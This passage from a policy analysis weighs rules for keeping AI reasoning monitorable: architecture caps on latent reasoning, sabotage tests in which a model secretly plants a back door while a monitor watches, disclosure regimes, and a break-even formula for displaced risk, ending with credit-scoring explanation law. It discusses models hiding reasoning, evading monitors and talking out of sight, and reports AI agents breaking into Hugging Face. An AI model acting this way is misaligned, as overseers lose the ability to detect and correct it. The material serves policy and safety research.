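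By the time a company can run the test, its staff have spent months on the model and have strong reasons to release it. The result will also be open to dispute, because testers have to decide how hard to push the model to evade the monitor and whether behaviour in a mock environment predicts behaviour in real use. The company would have this argument again with every new model, and supporters of binding rules expect it to lean towards release each time. If the model fails because of its architecture, the honest remedy is to return to the old design and repeat the training run. They think a company would be more likely to do a little extra training to "fix" the result and test again. A commitment on architecture moves the decision earlier, when less money is at stake. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) likewise observes that a company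 can drop an insufficiently monitorable design more cheaply when its research is at an early stage.

Sabotage tests also measure only a few kinds of misbehaviour that testers thought to look for, whereas written reasoning can reveal problems that nobody expected. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that he and other investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Knowing that the agents had passed a sabotage test would have been little help in reconstructing an unplanned event.

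Third, supporters worry that evidence of harm may arrive only after a company has committed to a design. Suppose researchers measure the longest task, in minutes of human work, that a model can do without writing anything down, and find that it doubles each generation with an ordinary transformer and triples with a latent design.

| Generation | Ordinary transformer | Latent design |
|---|---|---|
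| First | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Second | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Third | 16 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Fourth | 32 minutes | 108 minutes |

A test of the first generation would find no difference, and a sceptic could attribute the gap in the second to chance. By the third or fourth the harm would be plain, but the company would have built its software, hardware plans and research around the latent design. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that latent designs follow such a curve. Others in the discussion thought it would be easier to get a design withdrawn once clear evidence existed. The supporters agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would come in time, so they concluded that it was best to settle the question before companies had invested much.

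They also thought the two commitments could be combined. A limit on architecture would reduce the reliance on the tests, and the tests could catch problems that the limit missed.

One practical advantage of an architecture rule is that an inspector could measure compliance. For example, a regulator might cap opaque serial depth at twice that of some older model. If the older model had 100 layers, the cap would be 200 layers on the simplified count used earlier, so a new 100-layer model could run its stack twice for each token but not ten times. The cap would also prohibit an ordinary transformer with 250 layers, so the regulator would have to decide whether to limit recurrence or depth of any kind.

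Astra, however, would apparently pass a cap set at twice the depth of GPT-4. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI nonetheless reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and a much larger set of tasks that the model can do without written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline that are unrelated to recurrence. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, they can do more without writing, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI understates the effect of the new architecture. But if Pachocki is mostly right, a depth cap would prevent a much larger loss in future without stopping the one already under way. Pachocki asks for "widely mandated safety bars", which are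 closer to an outcome test than to a rule on design.

### Whether a ban would freeze the wrong design

Written reasoning is useful to overseers because they have no better way to read a model's thoughts. If researchers learned to read a model's internal numbers, a ban on latent reasoning would burden developers with a safeguard they no longer needed.

Some early results suggest that latent reasoning is not always harder to monitor than written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared the two on mathematics and question answering, checking whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint. When the researchers translated the latent reasoning into words and trained monitors on the translations, the monitors caught up in mathematics but not in question answering. On unfamiliar data, they again did fairly well in mathematics and worse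 in question answering. Spotting a hint is much easier than spotting a plan that a capable model is trying to hide, so these results support keeping a ban under review but hardly justify going without one.

A different design might also be easier to monitor than today's transformers. In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) propose training a model so that dangerous abilities sit in separate modules. A planning component would send each token to the relevant modules, and a monitor would track which were in use. If a model used its virology module and its components for deception and evading detection on the same task, the monitor could raise an alarm or switch off the virology module, even if the model had written nothing suspicious. Watts and Sokol have not yet tested the full design, and they list leakage between modules and some loss of capability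 among its possible weaknesses.

Their proposal counts against a rule that simply requires reasoning in text, because developers would get no credit under it for building anything better. It also supports part of the case for acting early. Developers may have to build this kind of separation into a model from the start, and Watts and Sokol think companies have invested far less in it than in reading chains of thought.

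The best reply to the freezing objection is to include an exit condition in the rule. The Frontier Model Forum's use of "until" already suggests one. A developer could use a latent design once it had shown that overseers learn as much from the new tools as they did from written reasoning. This would bring back tests, with the weaknesses supporters of an architecture commitment find in them. But the burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it does in Rudin's mandate, and the developer would have to meet it with smaller prototypes before paying for a full training run. If the evidence was unclear, the developer would have to keep using the old design.

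Lifting a ban could also be dangerous. The think tank report's co-author warns that if an agreement held for a few years and then collapsed, developers would rush to apply huge amounts of computing power to the newly permitted designs, and capabilities might jump suddenly. The co-author leans towards preserving written reasoning, but is "pretty undecided". A regulator could reduce the risk by raising a depth cap in steps, with new monitoring tests at each step, but only while the rule held.

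## The case for regulating results or disclosure instead of design

A third group wants much the same oversight as the supporters of architecture rules, but would let developers choose how to provide it as long as they pass an outcome test or meet a disclosure requirement.

One reason to leave design open is that architecture is only one of the things that affect how well a model can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write, called its chain of thought. Some architectural changes made models better at reasoning without writing, but so did better initial training on text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful work, and training on model-generated text could both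 make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. A good test of the finished model would pick up the combined effect of all four factors.

### A sabotage test before internal use

Evan Hubinger's 2026 proposal is an outcome test of this kind. Developers already argue in their risk reports that their models couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. This argument depends heavily on written reasoning, because current models struggle to plan difficult sabotage without writing out the details and aren't very good at controlling what they write. Hubinger thinks latent reasoning and training on the chain of thought are dangerous almost entirely because they could make this argument false, so he would test it directly.

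In such a test, a model working as an agent gets a main task, such as repairing a company's server software, and a secret side task, such as planting a back door. A monitor of about the same ability watches it work. The testers want to know whether the model could finish the side task unnoticed, even if it wouldn't attempt it by default, so they push it to try as hard as it can. The monitor may use any interpretability method (a technique for reading the model's internal numbers) that the company uses in practice. Companies would use a model internally only if the monitor still caught it. Hubinger would start with a joint statement from the companies, or a call for legislation, before anything as strong as a ban.

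He expects both sides of the dispute over written reasoning to find this acceptable. People who think latent reasoning is harmless usually say that interpretability tools will make up for the lost text. If they are right, their models will pass. People who want to keep written reasoning would get a rule that blocks any design that defeats the monitor. The test would also block an ordinary transformer that had learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while it sabotaged the server, whereas a ban on latent reasoning would allow that model. A company whose model failed could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to read.

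Commenters found several weaknesses, and Hubinger had already named the most awkward one, which is that someone must decide how much pressure to put on the model to evade the monitor. For now, he would train the model to beat the monitor on tasks like those in the test, and he thinks today's models would still get caught. He considers that approach too severe in the long run, and would prefer the test to apply about as much pressure to evade monitors as the model meets in its real training. But a tester would need to know a lot about that training to judge the right amount, and developers guard that information closely.

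One commenter saw it as an advantage that the test would cap capability, since larger models do more unwritten reasoning even if nobody trains them to hide anything. Hubinger had already argued that a company can always lift the cap by improving its monitors, but supporters of architecture rules doubt that anyone would judge the improvement fairly once an expensive model depended on the result. Some researchers also suspect that latent reasoning makes a model more likely to scheme, and the test wouldn't measure a model's inclination to try sabotage, only whether it could get away with it.

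Another commenter asked how the companies' argument could still hold after monitoring had failed to catch several serious incidents. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face break-in if it had been running, which partly answers the question. A model can therefore pass Hubinger's test and still do harm in a part of the company where nobody has switched the monitor on. An outcome test would also need to require that the monitor used in the test cover the model's real work.

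One critic proposed that companies commit to publishing their monitorability results, with an outside party vouching for the methods, rather than to reaching a set score. Companies would then have less reason to game the tests. They could also include informative tests that are too delicate to use as pass-or-fail requirements, such as planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether overseers find it.

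### Disclosure without the blueprints

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a detailed disclosure proposal on 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI published Astra's system card. Companies would report how much latent reasoning their designs allow, what they know about the monitorability of the resulting models, and what policy they follow when the two conflict.

For latent reasoning, Redwood suggests reporting opaque serial depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose weights are public. A company might say that its most widely used internal model has 1.8 times the depth of a named public model. This would show how much deeper the model is without revealing whether the company added layers or looped them. But agents could communicate out of sight while adding very little depth if they passed each other stored internal numbers instead of written messages, so Redwood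 also wants companies to disclose whether their agents do this.

A company could instead compare how well its models perform without written reasoning to how well they perform overall. Suppose past models gained 5 points on a test without written reasoning for every 10 points they gained on a general test. If a new design gains 10 points on the general test and 15 on the test without written reasoning, the second gain is 10 points more than the trend predicts. That excess would suggest that the design had moved reasoning out of the written text as well as making the model more capable.

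The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. They would include research prototypes that the company may never release. A disclosure law limited to released products would miss these prototypes, even though they show which designs the company is considering.

Outside evaluators would verify the depth figures, which Redwood thinks they could do without seeing the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report that the company had misled the evaluators. A company could hide a lie about its designs only if everyone who knew the truth stayed quiet. This approach protects trade secrets quite well, but it relies on employees knowing enough about the designs and being willing to speak.

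Outside experts would examine the evidence on monitorability more closely. They would see the unredacted results of the company's experiments, check that the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. They would then publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases a model's depth.

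Finally, each company would publish a policy on which designs it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that such a design was safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much of its research goes into those designs. Redwood accepts that all this would reveal some intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies it.

### What three developers already report

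Much of the information in such a regime would not be new. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper by Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest that appeared at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, assessed 21 possible disclosures. It recommended four indicators, along with access to the raw chain of thought for qualified outsiders. In a November update, Davies and Theo Bearman expanded the access requirement to include details of the architecture and counted it as a fifth indicator. They also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October.

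| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Audit result for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Tests of whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful acts that get past the monitor | Partial |
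| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions | Full |

Testers need several tests of faithfulness because a model's written reasoning can mislead in different ways. They can add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. They can alter the written steps to see whether the answer changes, which shows whether the model was using them. They can also reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning. If performance drops, the model may have been storing information in the exact wording, where an ordinary reader wouldn't find it.

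Uplift measures how much reading an agent's chain of thought helps an overseer catch harmful acts. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts by watching what the agent does and 85 when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If uplift fell to zero, a regulator would have little reason to protect written reasoning.

Davies and Bearman read their own table generously when they conclude that full reporting is feasible on the grounds that at least one company has reported something on every indicator. On four of the five indicators, no company earned more than a partial mark, which typically means it covered a single method or subject, or gave summaries in place of raw data. All three companies fully report the fifth, uplift (how much a model's written reasoning helps monitors), but they use different tasks and metrics, so readers can't tell which company's models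 produce the reasoning that helps most.

The indicators also cover symptoms better than causes. The audit's scoring system gave each candidate up to 25 points for qualities such as how informative it was and how easily outsiders could verify it. Access to the chain of thought scored 22, but the pressure that training puts on the chain of thought scored only 12, because outsiders can't verify it and companies regard it as highly sensitive. The November update calls this pressure the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. Redwood's proposal is somewhat better on causes because it covers how monitorability varies with training method.

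### What governments could ask for now

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the interpretability tools he hoped for, which he compared to an MRI scan of a model, were too undeveloped to mandate, since it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly.

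According to Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, by September 2026 he was among the industry leaders who thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to slow development. That view concerns speed, so it is compatible with his objection to mandating a particular kind of scan, and he doesn't appear to have withdrawn that objection. His company has moved a little towards sharing designs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* records that Anthropic said in October it would "generally seek" to give outside evaluators architectural information that was highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it warned of leaks.

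OpenAI wants binding rules on results. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". Under such regulation, a developer's duties would grow with what its models can do, and Lehane would apply them only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. Those laboratories would face common tests and independent assessment, and would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. Lehane also wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

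OpenAI's list contains no limit on architecture, which suits the company, since it had released Astra days before. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. She also counts an alignment test before deployment among OpenAI's demands, but Lehane describes such a test only as something OpenAI introduced for Astra before wider use inside the company, and doesn't say that the law should require it of everyone. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz notes that under OpenAI's plan, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety in exchange for the federal framework.

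A government could also start with its own purchases. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems, especially for high-stakes and national security work. An agency would count the risk of not understanding a system as part of its cost. For example, an agency that put this risk at $2 million for an opaque $10 million system would instead buy a more interpretable one for $11 million.

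But somebody has to come up with the $2 million. The memo concedes that agencies would need a ranking of systems by interpretability, and that defining one is "currently challenging". The hope in the memo is that federal research will produce the necessary measures. Until then, the preference could reward formal compliance.

### Who decides what counts as passing

Under every version of this position, people would argue about how to measure AI systems instead of how to design them. A bank's regulator can compare a lending model's predictions with years of repayments. Nobody has a comparable record of AI sabotage, so testers have to create the behaviour they want to measure, and their choices can determine the result.

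Redwood's sketch of a monitorability test includes several levels of effort. Testers can ask the model to evade the monitor, search for the prompt that makes it evade best, or train it to evade. If the monitor caught 98 of 100 attempts in the first case, 93 in the second and 71 in the third, the model would meet a pass mark of 95 only if testers did no more than ask. The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every action would catch every attempt but be useless.

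A developer that makes these choices itself will be tempted to make them in its own favour. If it hires an evaluator instead, it can look for a friendly one. Cotra doubts that anyone is ready to make these choices well. She argues that evaluators can't yet "verify" safety in any strict sense, because companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and because it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the benchmarks. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence first, so that scientists with no stake in a release can draw their own conclusions and see which evaluators are doing careful work. She expects that shared standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, will eventually be necessary.

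This favours disclosure over a pass mark for now, but companies can game disclosure too. Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing tests, partly so that companies can't train their models to beat a known one. That freedom also lets each company choose the test on which it looks best, which is one reason Davies and Bearman couldn't compare the three developers in their audit. The Frontier Model Forum recommends standardised evaluations that would give each model a concrete transparency score. These would make models easier to compare, but they would also be easier to game. A regulator could reduce this trade-off by fixing what the test measures and how much effort the testers put in, while keeping the tasks secret.

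Publishing bad news doesn't oblige anyone to act on it either, as OpenAI's release of Astra showed. UK AISI, the British government's testers, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The testers can document that trend without deciding how much weakening is too much, but a regulator with the power to block a release would have to decide.

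The policy that Redwood wants companies to publish would make a company state its standard of evidence before it knew how its new model had performed. If the company later lowered that standard, everyone could see. This would remove some of the pressure that supporters of architecture rules fear once a model is finished, though only a law could stop the company from lowering the standard openly.

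A law would also have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be for some years. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, writing for Google DeepMind's institute in September 2026, would require developers to show that any departure from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as an exit condition in an architecture rule would. If the regulator had to prove a model unsafe instead, the model would be allowed whenever tests were inconclusive.

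## What the disagreement turns on

The three camps disagree about how much safer a rule would make the work it covers, how much work would move outside its coverage, and how dangerous that work would then become. Anyone who estimates all three can calculate whether the rule lowers total risk. The risk values below are made up for illustration.

### The break-even share

Take a fixed amount of work, such as all the programming that AI agents do in one country in a year. Four quantities matter:

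- *B* is the harm to expect from this work without the rule.
- *C* is the harm to expect if all of it stays under the rule. It is an average over firms that really comply and firms that comply only on paper.
- *O* is the harm to expect if all of it moves beyond the rule's reach.
- *d* is the share that moves.

With the rule in place, total risk is

*(1 − d)C + dO*

and the rule does good if this comes to less than *B*. When *C* is below both *B* and *O*, the total equals *B* at a displaced share of

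*(B − C) / (O − C)*

This is the break-even share. If less work than that moves, the rule lowers total risk, and if more moves, the rule raises it.

Suppose *B* is 1, *C* is 0.7 and *O* is 1.5, so the rule cuts the risk from covered work by 30 per cent but raises the risk from work that escapes it by 50 per cent. The rule breaks even when 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5 per cent, of the work escapes. Total risk falls to 0.86 if 20 per cent escapes and rises to 1.10 if half does.

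In the second case, a regulator who watched only the covered work would see risk fall from 1 to 0.35 and miss the 0.75 that built up elsewhere. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulators often miss displaced harm because it crosses institutional boundaries and appears later. The harm may also change form, for example from a technical fault to an organisational one.

Formal compliance lowers the break-even share. Suppose half the covered firms buy an explanation screen that nobody uses and change nothing else. Their risk stays at 1 while the other firms' risk falls to 0.7, so *C* is 0.85 and the break-even share is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23 per cent. The table shows how the break-even share varies with formal compliance and with the danger of displaced work.

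| Firms complying only on paper | *C* | Break-even if *O* = 1.2 | Break-even if *O* = 1.5 | Break-even if *O* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 60% | 37.5% | 13% |
| Half | 0.85 | 43% | 23% | 7% |
| Nine in ten | 0.97 | 13% | 6% | 1.5% |

In the top left case, the rule still does good after more than half the work has left, but in the bottom right case it does harm once one job in fifty has left.

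If displaced work is no riskier than before, so that *O* equals *B*, displacement can cancel the rule's benefit but cannot raise total risk above its level without the rule. If 60 per cent of the work moved, total risk would be 0.88, and it would return to 1 only if all the work moved.

In the other case, the rule fails on the work it covers. If *C* is at least as high as *B*, and *O* is at least as high as *C*, the rule can't help, however little work moves. Weaker models or false assurance could cause this. Suppose staff at half the firms trust the useless explanation screen and stop checking the system's output, which raises the risk at those firms to 1.3. With the risk at the other half at 0.7, the average is 1, so the rule has achieved nothing even if no work has moved.

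### Leakage in climate policy

Climate economists call a similar problem carbon leakage. When a country taxes carbon, some of its steel and cement production may move abroad. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. If leakage exceeds 100 per cent, the policy raises global emissions. The break-even share is the share of work that must move for leakage to equal 100 per cent. In the first example it is 37.5 per cent, because risk then falls by 0.5625 under the rule and rises by the same amount outside it.

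Carbon leakage appears to be real but partial. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Addressing Carbon Leakage* cites research by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD that found average rates of 25 and 13 per cent. The IPCC reported one model with rates of up to 130 per cent, but that model assumed that the products were interchangeable and that production became cheaper with scale. Other researchers thought such rates unlikely because transport costs, local market conditions and product differences keep much production at home.

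These averages are a poor guide to AI. An AI company can serve customers abroad without shipping anything, so transport costs hardly limit it. An AI system may also be more dangerous where oversight is weaker, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it.

### Why the inspectability cost matters twice

A firm that faces an inspectability rule can comply properly, comply only on paper, or move the work elsewhere. Suppose proper compliance would cost it 3 per cent of revenue, paper compliance 5 per cent including expected fines, and moving 8 per cent. The firm would comply properly. If the cost of proper compliance rose to 10 per cent, it would comply only on paper. If the regulator then hired better inspectors, raising the expected cost of paper compliance to 15 per cent, the firm would move the work.

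Better enforcement has led developers to move elsewhere instead of complying only formally. To get proper compliance, the government would also have to make moving more expensive, perhaps through an international agreement, or reduce the inspectability cost. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* asks researchers to work on reducing that cost. One idea it mentions is paraphrasing a model's reasoning back to it during training, so that the model doesn't learn to depend on phrases only it can interpret.

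Climate research gives some support to this approach. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD paper covering 49 countries, found that carbon taxes and emissions trading increased the emissions embodied in imports. Non-price policies and support for cleaner technology tended to reduce them.

People also measure the burden of inspectability in different ways. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* measures it in computing power. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly and is easier to monitor, but the developer has to use more computation. Others measure the burden in money, or in the time a company loses to rivals.

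In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that testing a model for catastrophic risks might add $25 million, or 0.1 per cent, to a training cost of at least $25 billion. People at AI companies suggested that counting delay and complexity would raise this to 1 per cent, and he allowed perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of rules. A US lead of ten to one over China in computing power would then shrink to about 9.8 to one. If rules added so little to the burden of building a model, few developers would have much reason to cheat or leave.

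*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that compliance slows down a whole organisation. It argues that Facebook's legal department, which makes up about 2.5 per cent of the staff, slows the business by far more than 2.5 per cent.

Alexander was estimating the burden of tests and disclosure, and an architecture rule could be much more burdensome. The median guess in the informal poll of safety researchers was that latent reasoning would become ten times as efficient as written reasoning. If so, giving it up would wipe out a tenfold lead. But the advantage may be far smaller. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that the largest looped model in published research runs its layers only twice, which suggests that more loops don't always help.

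### What each camp assumes

Few participants in the debate state their assumptions as quantities, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| Quantity | Critics of mandates | Supporters of design rules | Supporters of outcome tests or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a rule, *B* | Modest, since opaque models often do better than people | Large, and growing as developers compete | Uncertain until outsiders see more evidence |
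| Risk under the rule, *C* | Close to *B* or above it | Well below *B* | Low if tests measure the right things, but hard to predict from design alone |
| Formal compliance | Large | Small, because inspectors can check a design | Large if firms choose their own tests, smaller with outside checks |
| Displaced share, *d* | Large | Small if the rule binds all serious rivals | Small, because developers can choose the cheapest way to comply |
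| Risk of displaced work, *O* | Large | Matters little if *d* is small | Matters little if *d* is small |
| Inspectability cost | Large | Small for scorecards, bearable at the frontier if rivals share it | Smaller when developers choose the method |

Critics don't need to be right about every row, because a rule can fail if *C* is high, even without any displacement, or if enough dangerous displacement outweighs its good effects on the firms it covers. But a firm that can keep its opaque model by doing paperwork has no reason to move. If every firm complied on paper and nobody trusted the paperwork, *C* would equal *B* and *d* would be zero, so the rule would waste money and leave safety unchanged.

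Supporters of design rules for frontier models often compare *C* with a future *B*, because they expect competition to make developers' systems harder to monitor. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says the same small amount of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model, which is another reason to expect *B* to grow. If *B* rose to 1.3 while *C* stayed at 0.7 and *O* at 1.5, the break-even share would double to 75 per cent. If *O* also rose in proportion to *B*, to 1.95, the share would still be 48 per cent. Someone who expects a race can therefore accept much more displacement than someone who expects *B* to stay about the same.

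But *C* may grow too. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI calls readable chains of thought a "fundamentally unsound basis for safety" and thinks it is a mistake to coordinate the industry around something so fragile. If he is right, a rule that protects written reasoning reduces risk only slightly or briefly, and may leave people trusting a safeguard that has stopped working. In the first example, a rise in *C* from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut the break-even share from 37.5 to about 17 per cent. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answers that a useful safeguard is worth keeping until it fails, especially without a replacement, and that researchers can measure how far to rely on it. His argument therefore works best if somebody keeps measuring and the rule can be changed in response to the results.

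Mowshowitz suggests a reason why *d* might stay small even without strict enforcement. Developers that lose the ability to monitor their models may end up with unreliable products that nobody, including the developers, wants to use. He isn't sure this would happen soon enough to prevent a disaster.

Supporters of outcome tests and disclosure rely less on any fixed estimate. The reports Redwood Research proposes would give outsiders evidence about *C* and the inspectability cost, but much less about *d* and *O*, because developers outside the rule would not file reports.

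### Where the formula can mislead

A stricter rule may change all four quantities in the formula, which treats them as independent. Suppose the regulator in the first example tightens the rule when 20 per cent of the work has moved and total risk is 0.86. Covered work becomes safer, with *C* falling from 0.7 to 0.5, but the displaced share rises to 45 per cent and *O* rises to 1.8. Total risk increases to about 1.09. The break-even share is still about 38 per cent, but the displaced share now exceeds it.

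TU Dresden (2025) describes a similar pattern in carbon policy. Small differences between countries' carbon taxes still reduce global emissions, but large ones can increase them. Firms that relocate production raise wages abroad, which makes cutting emissions there more expensive relative to polluting, so the relocated production becomes dirtier. With AI the cause would be different. For example, developers might first move the projects they least want inspected. If a rule led developers to invent cheap monitoring tools, though, companies outside its reach might adopt them, which would lower *O*.

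Companies also respond to what a rule requires of their business partners. In the earlier example, based on the model by Laufer and colleagues, a rule for the specialist alone lowered the product's safety from 10 points to 8, although no work moved. In the same model, a rule can also raise safety. If the regulator required each company to add 8 points, the product would reach 16, and each company would earn 160, spend 64 and keep 96, compared with 75 without a rule. Neither would add 8 points on its own, because the extra points would cost it more than they brought in, but both gain when both have to add them. A well-placed rule can therefore make companies better off and give them no reason to leave.

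The formula's biggest weakness at the frontier is its use of averages. Suppose 99 ordinary systems account for half of all risk and one frontier system for the other half. A rule makes the 99 systems 30 per cent safer, but the developer of the frontier system moves it abroad, where it becomes 50 per cent more dangerous. Total risk rises by 10 per cent, even though only 1 per cent of systems have moved. The displaced share therefore has to be the share of the original risk that moves, which is 50 per cent here. Nobody can measure that share well for harms that have never happened.

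Such a system may also be unlikely to exist. A commenter on Hubinger's proposal, in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, put the chance that designs with unlimited hidden reasoning become a problem at perhaps 25 per cent, but thought they could quickly become much more dangerous than today's drift towards unreadable text. If the harm from these designs becoming a problem were 10, they would add 2.5 to an expected risk of 1 from everything else. A ban that stopped them would then be worth having even if it raised the risk from everything else by half, to 1.5. But a single developer not covered by the ban could bring back most of the 2.5.

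## Credit scoring: what explanation rules did to models and lenders

For about fifty years, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, and they can see within a year or two which borrowers repaid. Credit scoring is therefore a good test of whether a duty to explain makes models worse, pushes lending towards firms with lighter oversight, or produces reasons that tell people very little.

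### What lenders must tell the people they refuse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Congress soon added a duty to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't simply say that her score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation suggests giving no more than four reasons and doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. But the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and a bank with an opaque model will find these hard to identify.

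The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a lender has used a consumer report, such as a credit bureau file. The lender must name the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice* adds that the notice should make clear that this company didn't make the decision, and that the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can then dispute any errors. PYMNTS also notes that when a lender has looked at an applicant's rental history, her rights depend on how the lender obtained it. A lender can therefore change its duties by changing where it gets its data, which is a small form of displacement.

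Both acts let a lender use any type of model, including a neural network, provided the lender can say truthfully what counted against the applicant.

### How a score becomes a reason

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with five factors and a pass mark of 200. An applicant has never missed a payment, but she has used 85 per cent of her card limits, opened her first account a year ago and applied for credit four times in the past six months.

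| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who only just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 70 | 60 | None |
| Card balances | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Recent applications | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Income against debts | 30 | 30 | None |
| **Total** | **155** | **205** | |

The lender ranks the factors by shortfall and translates each into a *reason code*, a stock phrase for that factor. Her notice would give three reasons: balances too high compared with limits, credit history too short, and too many recent applications.

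The commentary on Regulation B allows this method, but it also allows a comparison with all applicants instead of those who only just passed. If all applicants average 36 points for card balances and 38 for account age, her shortfalls become 16 and 23, and her short history moves to the top of the list. The lender can therefore truthfully give either factor as the main reason, even though the model is completely readable and her score hasn't changed.

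She also can't learn from the notice what would get her the loan. If card balances can earn at most 60 points, paying off her cards would raise her score to 195, and the lender would refuse her again.

A neural network has no column of points, so the lender needs another way to divide the shortfall. One common method starts with a typical approved applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's details one at a time. Say the typical applicant scores 205, and only the card balances and account age differ. Swapping in the balances first lowers the score by 10 points, and swapping in the account age then lowers it by another 40. In the opposite order, the account age lowers it by 15 and the balances by 35. Averaging the two orders gives 22.5 points for the balances and 27.5 for the account age. These averages are called Shapley values, and popular explanation software estimates them for models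 with hundreds of inputs.

With that many inputs, the software has to take shortcuts, and the lender has to decide what counts as typical. For *Machine Learning Explainability and Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools from seven companies. Some tools reliably identified the features that drove a lending model's decisions, others didn't, and none was best at everything. A lender can therefore give accurate reasons for an opaque model's decisions, but buying an explanation tool is no evidence that it does.

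### The duty remains, but the guidance has gone

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, tried to make the duty stricter for complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender may not base credit decisions on a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no excuse. It also warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders might be unable to check them if a model is hard to interpret. This came close to an architecture rule, because a lender that couldn't check its explanations would have had to change its model.

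The bureau's sample notice contains a checklist of common reasons. In 2023 the bureau said that a lender using AI could not tick the nearest reason if that reason didn't accurately describe what had happened, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reported.

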